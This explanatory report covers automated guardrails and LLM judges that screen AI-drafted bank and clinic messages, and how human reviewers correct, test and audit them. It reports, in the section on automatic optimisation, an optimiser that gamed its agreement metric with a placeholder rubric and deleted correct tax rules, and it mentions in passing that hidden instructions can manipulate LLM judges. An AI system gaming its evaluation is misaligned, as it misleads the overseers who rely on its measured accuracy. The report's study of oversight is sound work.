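# Human Correction of Automated LLM Guardrails and Responsibility for Regulated Review

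## What are automated output checks, and where do people come in?

An automated output check, or guardrail, is software that checks text written by a large language model (LLM) before it reaches the reader. The guardrail can pass the text, block it, rewrite it or hand the case to a person (escalation). Banks, brokerages, hospitals and clinics have begun to let LLMs draft messages to customers and patients, and a wrong message can break a rule or hurt someone. Guardrails also make mistakes, so people are involved at several points. Some approve individual messages, some correct the guardrail's decisions so that engineers can adjust it, and some review how well the whole system works.

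In one invented case, a brokerage customer writes that she will need her savings in a year and asks about a bond fund. The model drafts a reply saying that the fund has paid about 5% a year and that "your money will be there when you need it", which no bond fund can guarantee. In a second invented case, a clinic patient asks what to take for a sore knee, and the model suggests ibuprofen. Her chart lists warfarin, a blood thinner, and taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

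### From draft to customer

Drafting usually involves more than one step. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes the process at a large Dutch academic hospital in 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo first categorized each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which included selected items from the patient's chart, such as allergies and the medication list. GPT-4 then wrote the draft. In a system like this, the prompt would have listed warfarin when the model recommended ibuprofen, but a model can fail to use information in its prompt.

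The guardrail then reads the draft, often together with the question and some background. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at IBM that separates the verdict on a text from the action taken. Small detectors label the text in parallel, and a separate software component, the policy manager, then passes it, masks part of it or blocks it. An operator (the firm or health provider that runs the system and sends the messages) can therefore apply different policies in different countries without rebuilding the detectors. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) lists other possible actions, including regenerating the answer and adding qualifiers. The fund reply, for example, might go out with an added sentence about the risk of loss.

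Many systems also screen the incoming question, but that cannot replace a check on the answer. Neither the customer nor the patient asked anything improper. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,020 question-and-answer pairs based on Chinese financial regulation. In 2.9% of the pairs, a compliant question drew a violating answer. In another 44.9%, the question was improper but the answer was acceptable, so a filter on questions alone would have blocked many good answers. Dou and colleagues generated many of the questions to provoke violations, so these percentages don't show how often a bank would meet either combination.

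After the verdict, a person may review the draft, either because the guardrail escalated it or because the operator requires review of every message of that type. The message is then sent or withheld, and the system stores a trace of the input, the context, the output, the guardrail's verdict and the software versions in use. Without the versions, nobody can later establish which guardrail passed the fund reply. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokerages, suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when.

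### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges

A fixed rule checks for set words or patterns and reacts the same way every time. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a tutorial from the workflow software company Temporal, an LLM rated as safe a promotional post that contained an email address. A rule against contact details overrode that rating and blocked the post, and the system recorded the LLM's reasoning alongside the override so that an auditor could see both. This predictability is useful because instructions hidden in a text can manipulate an LLM but have no effect on a pattern match. However, a fixed rule checks wording rather than meaning. A brokerage rule against the word "guaranteed" would allow "your money will be there when you need it" and block a reply that correctly warned that returns are not guaranteed.

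A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. DeLuca and colleagues trained one to recognise health advice. On a public benchmark, its precision was 86.6% (the share of its flags that were right) and its recall was 88.8% (the share of true cases it caught). Classifiers are fast and cheap to run. But a traditional classifier is not given the policy it enforces, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It infers the policy from the labelled examples, so somebody has to retrain it when the policy changes. If the clinic revises its advice on painkillers, the classifier will keep applying the old advice until it is retrained.

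An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on another model's output. It reads the draft alongside a rubric, the written criteria for an acceptable message. An operator can change the standard by editing the rubric, without retraining the judge, but the rubric may have little effect on the verdict.

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the rule they are given. They gave five models cases from 20 regulatory and platform-policy domains, then changed the governing rule but not the case. Deleting the rule changed 5.3% of verdicts. Reversing its obligations, so that "must" became "must not", changed 7.0%, and substituting a rule from an unrelated domain changed 8.2%. Yet the four general-purpose models were right in 90–92% of cases. Many of the cases were probably easy enough to decide on the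 facts alone, and Sadhu and colleagues do not conclude that the models ignored the rule. The study used open models from 2024, and newer judges may follow a rubric more closely. Even so, an operator that tightens its rubric should not assume that the verdicts will change to match, even if the judge was accurate before.

Classifiers and judges overlap. The detector that Dou and colleagues trained is a language model that reads written definitions of each risk, but it also learned from nearly half a million labelled examples. On answers, it scored 85.4 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The best general-purpose LLM, many times larger but without that training, scored 64.1. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model. This evidence suggests that labels are still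 needed even as models improve.

Operators can also combine the methods. OpenAI runs small classifiers over everything in some domains and sends only what they flag to its slower judge. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a tiered system in which a guard model scores each request. The system blocks high-scoring requests, allows low-scoring ones, and checks the generated answer only when the score falls in between.

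### False passes and false blocks

A guardrail makes a false pass when it lets a violating output through, and a false block when it stops an acceptable one. Collaco, Wood and colleagues counted both at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026). Physicians and an LLM judge independently classified the same 1,285 answers that an AI assistant had given to 112 surgical patients.

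| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct (928) | 878 | 50 (false blocks) |
| Physicians: incorrect (357) | 35 (false passes) | 322 |

The judge reviewed answers retrospectively and had no influence on care, so these are the errors it would have made if it had screened answers before they reached patients. It would have cut the share of incorrect answers among those reaching patients from 27.8% to 3.8% and held back about one in nineteen correct answers. "Incorrect" here includes incomplete answers and replies to questions outside the assistant's scope, so not all 35 false passes were dangerous.

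An LLM judge did less well on a finer-grained task. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge to find errors in drafts from Stanford Health Care, with a list of 59 error types ranging from clinical mistakes to lack of empathy. Physicians found at least one error in 57 of 100 sampled messages. The better of two versions of the judge flagged 36, so it passed at least 21 messages in which the physicians had found errors.

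The harm from a false pass is obvious when the customer puts next year's rent into the fund or the patient bleeds. False blocks are easier to overlook because there is no bad message to complain about. But a patient who hears nothing from the clinic may take the ibuprofen anyway, and a customer who gets no answer may miss her deadline to sell.

Cutting off an answer partway can be worse than blocking it completely. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 health questions into Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with a filter for requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The filter rerouted 243 questions to another model before any answer appeared and cut off 21 answers partway through. The other model may have answered the rerouted questions well, but the study did not record whether it did. No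 one independently confirmed that every question was harmless. Adiniaev and colleagues considered the interrupted answers more worrying because the reader gets some of the advice without the qualification that usually follows. For example, a reader might see "You can take ibuprofen" but not "unless you take a blood thinner".

When violations are rare, most of the texts a guardrail flags may be harmless, even if it seldom makes mistakes. On test data with many true cases, 96% of the flags from IBM's self-harm detector were correct. On text that volunteers had submitted to an open-source project, only 30% to 38% were correct, although the detector missed no violations and wrongly flagged fewer than four in a thousand harmless texts. Among 10,000 texts with 14 real violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.24% adds about 24 false flags to the 14 true ones. In IBM's case, a team of about ten people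 had to sort the flags.

### Approving, labelling and auditing

The phrase "human in the loop" covers jobs with quite different effects. An approver reads one draft before it goes out and decides whether to send, edit or stop it. That decision affects only that message. Hospital pilots have relied heavily on this step. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in live use, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. The Association of Banks in Singapore suggests matching the amount of human review to the risk, so a person might check every output in some high-risk uses, while minor tasks need only periodic oversight.

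Labelling happens afterwards and affects future messages. A labeller opens a stored trace and adds the verdict they consider correct, ideally with a reason, which makes it a labelled trace. A guardrail's calibration set is the set of labelled traces that engineers use to adjust it or measure its errors. How a correction changes a guardrail depends on the kind of guardrail. At the Mayo Clinic, the team refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions and then froze it. Two physicians then classified each interaction without seeing each other's view, and they discussed disagreements with a third physician when necessary. None of this work changed an answer that a patient received.

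Even expert labellers disagree. The three financial specialists who labelled the benchmark for Dou and colleagues initially agreed 86.9% of the time. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 of the original 1,050 pairs because they could not agree on them.

An auditor examines the whole system rather than single messages, checking how often the guardrail errs in each direction, whether the traces are complete, and whether reviewers ever stop anything. Some faults can be found only at this level. For example, a reviewer who reads one correct verdict from an LLM judge cannot tell that the judge would have given the same verdict with the rule deleted. Sadhu and colleagues could discover this only by altering the rule across thousands of cases.

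These jobs are easy to confuse, partly because one person may do all of them and partly because a single action can serve two purposes. At Stanford, for example, the system retrieved up to five similar past exchanges for each new draft and showed the judge how clinicians had replied. Those clinicians had been answering patients, not labelling anything, but their replies became part of the standard the judge used to assess later drafts.

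### Who does what

The operator is what EU law calls the deployer. One or more vendors supply the model, the guardrail or the labelling service. At the Dutch hospital, OpenAI models running on Microsoft's cloud generated drafts within Epic's record system, and Epic chose the four message categories. Labellers may be the operator's own staff or a vendor's contractors. A licensed reviewer is someone whose professional registration lets them approve the content, such as a physician or, at a US brokerage, a registered principal.

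These roles do not fully match who has control. The Association of Banks in Singapore observes that developers largely manage the design and underlying data of foundation models, and banks have limited influence over either. It also names weak third-party accountability as a risk, but leaves it outside the handbook's scope.

Suppose the ibuprofen reply goes out and the patient bleeds. The physician who approved it signed the message, but she did not choose the guardrail or set its threshold, and she may have read the draft less closely because it had passed. Months earlier, a labeller following someone else's rubric had marked several similar replies as acceptable, and those labels helped train the guardrail to pass this one. The labeller never signed anything a patient would see. The registered principal who approves the fund reply could be in the same position as the physician. Writers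 on responsibility call it an accountability gap when nobody both controlled the cause of the harm and has to answer for it. The operator seems the natural party to hold accountable because it hired the reviewer and put the guardrail into service, but the law does not settle the matter everywhere. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis of the EU's AI Act which found that the Act's rules for general-purpose models leave accountability for harm after deployment substantially unresolved.

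## How does a reviewer's correction change the check?

An operator can buy or download a ready-made guardrail, but the evidence suggests it will miss most of what financial rules forbid. Reviewers' corrections can help it catch some of what it misses. The operator can apply a correction in several ways, which differ in speed, cost and how easy they are to reverse.

### Why ready-made guardrails need correcting

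Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg measured the gap in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025). They first listed content risks for investment firms, brokers and the companies that sell them technology. The list has twelve named categories and two open ones for risks specific to a jurisdiction or a product. Some categories, such as offensive language and personal data, also appear in general-purpose lists. Others are specific to finance. "Financial services impartiality" covers advice to buy or sell, price forecasts and recommended brokers, while "financial services misconduct" covers non-public information, market abuse and bribery. The sentence "your money will be there when you need it" would probably fall under impartiality because it predicts an investment's value.

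The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which participants tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. The events produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs, of which trained annotators marked 5,898 inputs and 772 outputs as violations. Subject experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag. Gehrmann and colleagues ran four open guardrails as supplied, then ran them again after adding the missing categories to their prompts. In each cell below, the first figure is for the guardrail as supplied and the second is for the expanded prompt.

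| Guardrail | Violating inputs caught | Violating outputs caught | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% → 2% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% → 23% | 12% → 13% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% → 22% | 11% → 12% | 0.5% → 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% → 35% | 2% → 25% | 0% → 32.8% |

As supplied, no guardrail caught more than 12% of the violating outputs. The expanded prompt made a large difference only to ShieldGemma, which then flagged a third of the ordinary questions. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had tied the guardrails to their original categories, so new instructions had little effect. The guardrails also performed poorly on topics they were trained to cover. On topics such as violence and weapons, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 34 out of 100, while its developers had reported 94 on their own test data. Because many of the inputs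 were deliberate attacks, catch rates could differ in ordinary use.

Newer guardrails that take the operator's own policy as input can do better. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared several of them at the US bank Capital One. On a set of custom policies, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 73.7, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7 and the team's own model scored 88.2. However, the test covered users' inputs, and its policies came from public safety datasets rather than financial rules.

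*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) reports a test closer to regulated messages. On 200 health questions and answers checked for regulatory compliance, gpt-oss-safeguard was right 75% of the time and the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 85%. Reading the policy helps, but a guardrail that misjudges a quarter of these answers still needs correcting.

### What a correction contains

Suppose a reviewer at the brokerage opens the trace of the fund reply and sees that the LLM judge passed it. She marks it as a violation and adds a reason: "This implies the customer can't lose money. A bond fund can fall in value."

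MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, the documentation for an open-source tool that manages such traces, describes how software stores the correction. Each trace must carry both the judge's verdict and the person's under the same name, because the software learns by comparing them. MLflow recommends at least ten traces, with at least 30% positive and 30% negative examples. A set of only false passes would contain only violations, so reviewers also need to label acceptable messages.

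A stored correction has no effect until a person or a program turns it into a change. There are six main routes.

| Route | What the operator stores | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed rule | A pattern and an action | With the next message | Delete the rule |
| Move a threshold | A number | With the next message | Restore the old number |
| Rewrite the rubric | A new version of the text | As soon as someone has edited it | Restore the old version |
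| Store the case as an example | The case, the right verdict and the reason | Within seconds or minutes | Delete the record |
| Optimise the prompt automatically | A new prompt and the corrections behind it | After a run of minutes or hours | Restore the old prompt |
| Retrain | New model weights or a small add-on | After labelling and training | Reload the old weights or remove the add-on |

An operator can undo a change only if they kept the earlier version, and undoing it doesn't recall the messages sent while it was in force. If the change was made by retraining, the operator can go back to the old model but usually can't remove one bad correction without training again.

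### Fixed rules and thresholds

Fixed rules suit corrections about things that always look alike. In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used synthetic company data to test a guardrail that combines pattern matching with several language-based detectors. When they removed the pattern matching, the share of personal-data leaks it caught fell from 70% to 15%. But four simpler systems built from patterns, keywords and name recognition caught none of the 45 content-policy violations. A brokerage could therefore write a dependable rule against sending out account numbers, but not one that covers every paraphrase of the fund reply.

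Some guardrails score each message for risk and block it if the score reaches a threshold. In the design by Desai and colleagues, false blocks lead to adjusted thresholds, while false passes lead to new terms for the detectors and updated classifiers. Moving a threshold takes seconds, but it affects every message with a score near it. If the fund reply scored 0.62 and the threshold was 0.70, lowering the threshold to 0.60 would stop the reply, along with every harmless message that scored between 0.60 and 0.70.

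No threshold can separate a harmful message from a harmless one with the same score. On one synthetic dataset, the SafeGPT system flagged 78.6% of the harmless prompts because it treated company terms as sensitive even in harmless contexts. Desai and colleagues describe this as a deliberate preference for protecting company secrets. A higher threshold might have released many of those prompts, but possibly some real leaks too. A detector that can tell harmless uses of company terms from leaks would be a better remedy.

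### Rewriting the rubric

The evidence is mixed on whether adding a reviewer's reason to the rubric improves the check. Adding it is the obvious response because the reason often sounds like a missing rule.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running LLM judges, mostly in contract and compliance review. But its test of rubric edits used a judge that scored code quality, because that was the only task where both the judge and the reference labels gave numeric scores. The judge rated 54 software directories from 1 to 5. With the original rubric, it matched the reference score on 25 of them, and its average error was 0.67 points.

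Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions to counter leniency, capped the scores for known defects and added step-by-step checks. Agreement never rose above 25 and once fell to 23. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's content the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. Agreement rose to 28 and the average error fell to 0.57.

These differences are small, and repeating an unchanged test could change a result by about one case. Only 15 of the 54 directories had human scores. For the other 39, Wahi used scores from a model tuned to imitate the human scorers, so the study mostly measured agreement with another model. Still, four rounds of editing produced no gain, which fits Sadhu and colleagues' earlier finding that deleting or reversing a rule changed few verdicts.

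One of Wahi's examples suggests why more instructions may not help. The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that silently discarded every error. Its explanation referred to the right part of the code but praised the fault as defensive error handling, so telling the judge to look more carefully would not have fixed the mistake.

Better instructions can make a large difference when a judge has misread the task. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) gave four small models either a short rubric or the full guideline that human annotators had used. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level and negative values mean systematic disagreement. On toxicity, the full guideline improved all four models and raised one from −0.40 to 0.76. Another model had partly reversed the scale when given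 the short rubric. For bias and personalisation, the full guideline helped some models and hurt others, so an operator has to test each version.

### Storing the case as an example

A judge can also learn from a correction by reading the case itself. *MemAlign*, a method from the US data and AI software company Databricks, combines stored cases with general guidelines. It changes only what the judge's model reads before giving a verdict, not the model itself.

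When a reviewer explains a correction, a language model turns the explanation into a guideline that could apply to other cases. It might turn the correction to the fund reply into "Treat any assurance about an investment's future value as a guarantee, whatever the wording". MemAlign also stores the difficult cases with the reviewer's verdict. For each new message, the software gives the judge all the guidelines and the most similar stored cases (five in the company's tests). A later question about a different bond fund would probably lead the software to retrieve the corrected reply. If the policy changes, the operator can delete or overwrite the outdated records, and the software updates the memory to match.

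Databricks compared MemAlign with three automatic prompt optimisers, using up to 50 corrected examples from each dataset. MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03, while the optimisers took between 9 and 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. On cases it had already seen, MemAlign often exceeded 90% accuracy, while the optimisers tended to level off between 70% and 90%. On new cases, it was better than the optimisers at judging whether answers were correct and about as good on the other criteria. High accuracy on familiar cases mostly reflects the judge's ability to repeat a correction, so the results on new cases are a better guide to future messages.

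Some judges improved after as few as two to ten examples. With five or fewer, written explanations worked slightly better than verdicts alone, but the difference shrank with more examples. A busy compliance officer might therefore do better to explain five corrections than to only label them. Searching the memory adds 0.8 to 1 second to each verdict.

Databricks ran these tests on its own product. The datasets included health answers that medical experts had annotated for the app maker Flo Health, as well as questions about company finances, but none consisted of messages that regulations required a brokerage or clinic to approve.

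A second test from the company shows more clearly where the method fails. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used nine judges to grade machine-learning notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) from 1 to 3. Experts had graded 50 notebooks and briefly explained their scores. The team repeatedly corrected the judges on three quarters of the notebooks and tested them on the rest. The average gap between judge and expert scores fell by 74% to 89% on three of the nine criteria. On handling missing data, for example, it fell from 0.474 to 0.053 points.

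On data exploration, the judge got slightly worse, although the change could have been due to chance. The experts had disagreed most on that criterion, so the judge had no consistent standard to learn from. When Nosov and colleagues used the guidelines without the stored cases, the improvement on missing data disappeared, and the judge's error on a criterion where it had been nearly perfect rose from 0.062 to 0.396. A guideline that sounds sensible can make the judge get verdicts wrong that it previously got right, and the stored cases seem to limit how broadly the judge applies the guideline.

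### Automatic optimisation and judge drift

A prompt optimiser is a program that writes new versions of a judge's instructions, tests them on labelled traces and keeps the version whose verdicts best match people's. It can test far more versions than a person could, but it will also exploit any flaw in the labels or the scoring.

Wahi describes an optimiser that replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained scores, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's real verdicts had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimiser selected the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

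In another case, an import error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The AI system under test correctly flagged the omission, but the wrong label made its answer look like a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from that system's instructions. A person editing the instructions manually might have questioned the removal of a correct rule.

Optimisation also has to be repeated. Judge drift is the loss of agreement between an unchanged judge and the intended human standard as the cases change. For example, a judge calibrated on questions about bond funds may do worse when customers start asking about a new product. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) built a system that monitors a judge for drift and repeatedly updates its prompt.

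The system makes four decisions:

- **When to update.** It can follow a schedule or react to errors. The scheduled version updated the prompt after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 messages. The reactive version updated it when the average error over the latest 20 or 50 labelled messages reached a set limit.
- **Which optimiser to run.** The simplest of the five options wrote twelve candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one, and kept the current rubric if none did better. Two others revised the instructions after analysing past cases, and one of these could also add examples. The remaining two only searched for the best set of examples to show the judge. The system could also run several optimisers in sequence.
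- **Which feedback to use.** By default, it wrote new prompts from the corrections received since the last update and compared them on the batch before that.
- **What the new prompt should be.** The chosen optimiser proposes the text, and the judge uses it from the next message.

To test recovery, Kleinkop and colleagues ran streams of 500 turns from online-shopping chats, which people had rated from 1 to 5. After turn 214 they abruptly changed the mix of ratings. They compared each updated judge with one that kept its original prompt.

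In one type of stream, a small GPT judge with a medium-sized version of the rubric-writing optimiser had 58% less error than the unchanged judge just before the shift, but 12% more immediately afterwards. After the next scheduled update it had 11% less error than the unchanged judge, and by the end it had 25% less. In another type of stream, the same set-up had about double the unchanged judge's error after the first update following the shift, but finished with 36% less. The updates had probably fitted the rubric too closely to the earlier messages, but Kleinkop and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

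Other set-ups performed better after the shift. By the end, all twelve combinations of judge and optimiser beat the unchanged judge, but most did so by a smaller margin than before the shift. No optimiser was best for both judge models tested. In an earlier test without drift, one of the stronger combinations used about 19 million tokens (the units of text that models process) on a 500-turn stream.

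Reacting quickly to errors helped. With a 20-message window and a low error limit, the rubric-writing optimiser's average error was 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. One of the instruction-revising optimisers had an average error of 0.49 with these settings and 0.59 on the fixed schedule. These settings also triggered the most updates.

This would be harder to achieve at a brokerage than in the experiment, where every turn immediately received a correct human rating. If reviewers label one message in a hundred, a window of 20 labeled messages takes 2,000 messages to fill. If they label only the messages that the guardrail stopped, the calculation omits false passes, so the system could report good agreement while violations go out.

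### Retraining

Retraining changes the model itself or adds a trained component to it. Janusko and colleagues used a light version that put 32 learned vectors (lists of numbers that the model processes like words) before the judge's normal input and left the model's own weights unchanged. The operator can store the vectors in a separate file and remove them to restore the original judge.

The team trained a separate add-on for each combination of model and criterion, using 9,615 human-rated chatbot replies, and tested the add-ons on another 1,941. Agreement with the annotators improved in all twelve combinations. Average errors fell from between 0.89 and 2.64 points on the five-point scale to between 0.35 and 0.82. The best of the four models, which is small enough for an operator to run itself, agreed with the annotators more closely than two larger OpenAI models that had received only a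 short rubric.

The add-on improves the check but makes corrections harder to inspect. A compliance officer can read a rubric or a stored case, but can't tell from a list of vectors what a correction changed. The add-on is also trained for one model and one task, so an operator that switches to a new judge model should expect to train and test again.

Few operators will have thousands of corrections for one rule. Mazza and Levi, who work for the vendor Plurai, generate the training cases instead. A language model uses a written policy and a few unlabelled examples to write borderline cases, each with a proposed verdict. A panel of other models debates each case, and only those on which the whole panel agrees are kept. On the health-compliance task, training on these cases raised a small model's accuracy from 80% to 89%, slightly above that of the much larger GPT-4.1.

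This approach could save reviewers a lot of labelling, but people still have to label real messages to check whether the generated cases leave something out. If the written policy omits something that an experienced reviewer knows, the generated cases will probably omit it too.

### One correction and its side effects

The brokerage's rubric contains the line "The reply must not guarantee a return". The judge passed the fund reply, which promised access to the money, because it did not mention a guaranteed return. After reading the reviewer's reason, a compliance analyst replaces the line with a broader one, "The reply must not state or imply that the customer's money is safe or will be available on a given date". The judge now blocks the fund reply.

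The brokerage also sends accurate, useful messages like "Your sale settles on Thursday, and you can withdraw the money then". The revised judge blocks this message because it gives a date when money will be available. The analyst won't discover this mistake by rerunning the judge on the fund reply.

A held-out regression test can show how a correction changes the check. The brokerage sets aside labelled traces that nobody used to write the rubric, then runs the old and new versions on all of them. The invented results below are for 300 replies, of which reviewers had marked 40 as violations and 260 as acceptable.

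| | Original rubric | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes (of 40) | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| False blocks (of 260) | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Verdicts that match the reviewers' | 280 | 280 | 285 |

The first revision catches seven additional violations but also blocks seven additional acceptable replies. Total agreement stays at 280, so a test that reports only the total, like the sample test in MLflow's documentation, would show no change. An operator would need to extend that sample test to count false passes and false blocks separately.

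The analyst reads the seven new false blocks and finds that six are about settlement dates. She narrows the line: "The reply must not state or imply that an investment will keep its value or that the customer can sell it without loss. It may state when money from a completed sale will arrive." The second revision removes those six false blocks but lets one more violation through. The brokerage has to decide whether six fewer false blocks justify one more missed violation. It also has to decide whether differences this small could be due to chance, which depends on the number of labelled cases.

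The analyst wrote the second revision to fix the failures she had read, so its good result on those messages is little evidence of how it will perform on new ones. In Wahi's work, a judge tuned on 15 directories reached 80% agreement on them but only 52% on the full set of 54. To avoid this problem, the analyst can keep two sets. She can read every failure in the first, but the second stays frozen and she sees only its overall results. Wahi's automated system uses a frozen set like this for its larger test suites. On the largest, performance rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 frozen cases, which suggests that the gain was real.

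A proposed change needs to be tested as well as reviewed. In Wahi's system, another language model reviewed each edit before the software applied it. Six edits that passed this review made performance worse, and in one case the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. The software reversed all six because it reran the tests after every edit and kept only changes that did not lower the pass rate. Rerunning tests also makes sense after adding a guideline in MemAlign or retraining a classifier, since either can change verdicts on cases very different from the one that prompted the correction.

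The test can reveal only the side effects that its cases cover. If the 300 replies had all been about funds, the brokerage would not have noticed the settlement problem until customers stopped receiving those messages. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a rubric edit can preserve a judge's agreement with people on a benchmark and still shift its verdicts on other kinds of cases. The brokerage should therefore draw its test cases from every type of message that the judge screens, and add new types as they appear. If a bad revision still gets through, the brokerage can use the rubric version stored in each trace to find the messages that the judge wrongly passed or blocked under it.

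## How many labelled cases does it take to trust a check?

In the brokerage's regression test, the first revision missed 5 of 40 violations and the second missed 6. That difference could easily be chance. A check that misses 6 of 40 could plausibly have a true miss rate from about 6% to 30%. Narrowing that range takes more labelled violations, and finding them takes a lot of review when nearly every message is acceptable.

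### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and kappa

Suppose the brokerage's model drafts 10,000 messages and 2% of them violate the rubric. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of violations that the check flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable messages that it passes. A check with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would produce these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
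|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 180 | 20 (false passes) | 200 |
| Acceptable | 490 (false blocks) | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 180 out of 670, or 27%. Raw agreement, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94.9%, but this figure is misleading because software that passed every message would score 98% and catch nothing.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a panel of LLMs that flagged 1.7% of the items in a grammar benchmark as faulty, when 5.5% actually were. Even if every flag had been right, the panel would have missed more than two thirds of the faulty items. It still looked accurate because most items were sound.

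Cohen's kappa tries to fix this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the check flags 6.7% of messages and the correct labels mark 2% as violations. If the two were unrelated, they would both flag 0.13% of messages and both pass 91.4%, so chance agreement is about 91.6%. Kappa is then (94.9 − 91.6) ÷ (100 − 91.6), or about 0.40, compared with 0 for software that passed every message.

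However, kappa also changes with the violation rate. The LLM judge that Collaco and colleagues tested at the Mayo Clinic had almost the same sensitivity and specificity as the check in this example, but 28% of the answers it graded were incorrect.

| | Mayo Clinic test | 10,000-message example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violating or incorrect texts | 28% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
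| Raw agreement | 93% | 95% |
| Precision | 87% | 27% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.40 |

A low kappa can mean that a check is poor or only that violations are rare, but an operator that read only the kappa scores would think the second check was much worse. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes a low kappa despite high agreement as a paradox that arises when one outcome dominates. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which an LLM judge of coding agents had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation but slightly below zero on two rare types, despite high raw agreement.

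Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging sensitivity and specificity instead, because neither depends on how common violations are. They compared two judges on 1,000 cases, of which 83 were violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable cases, while Judge B missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. B had higher raw agreement (90% to 85%), but A had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

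Balanced accuracy suited Collot and colleagues' aim of comparing how often different models misbehave, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to put a check into service. In the 10,000-message example, one percentage point of sensitivity affects 2 messages and one point of specificity affects 98, yet balanced accuracy weights them equally. A compliance officer needs to see both counts to decide whether preventing two false passes justifies 98 false blocks.

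### How many violations a test needs

Suppose the brokerage wants to show that its check misses fewer than 5% of violations. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the check would catch any one violation with probability 0.95 and *n* in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 5.1% for 58 violations and 4.9% for 59. So if the check catches all 59, the brokerage can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%.

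The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. When a test of *n* cases finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Only violations count towards the 59. At a violation rate of 2%, the brokerage would need to label about 59 ÷ 0.02 = 2,950 randomly drawn messages to find that many. At two minutes per message, that would take nearly 100 hours. About half of samples that size would contain fewer than 59 violations, so the brokerage would need to plan to label about 3,600 messages to be 95% sure of finding enough. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 299 violations without a miss, or about 15,000 messages.

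A zero-miss test also fails many good checks. A check with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 violations. The brokerage can allow for a few misses by testing more cases:

| Misses allowed | Violations needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Random messages at a 2% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 |

It has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with 59 cases, finds a miss and keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable, it gives a bad check several chances to pass.

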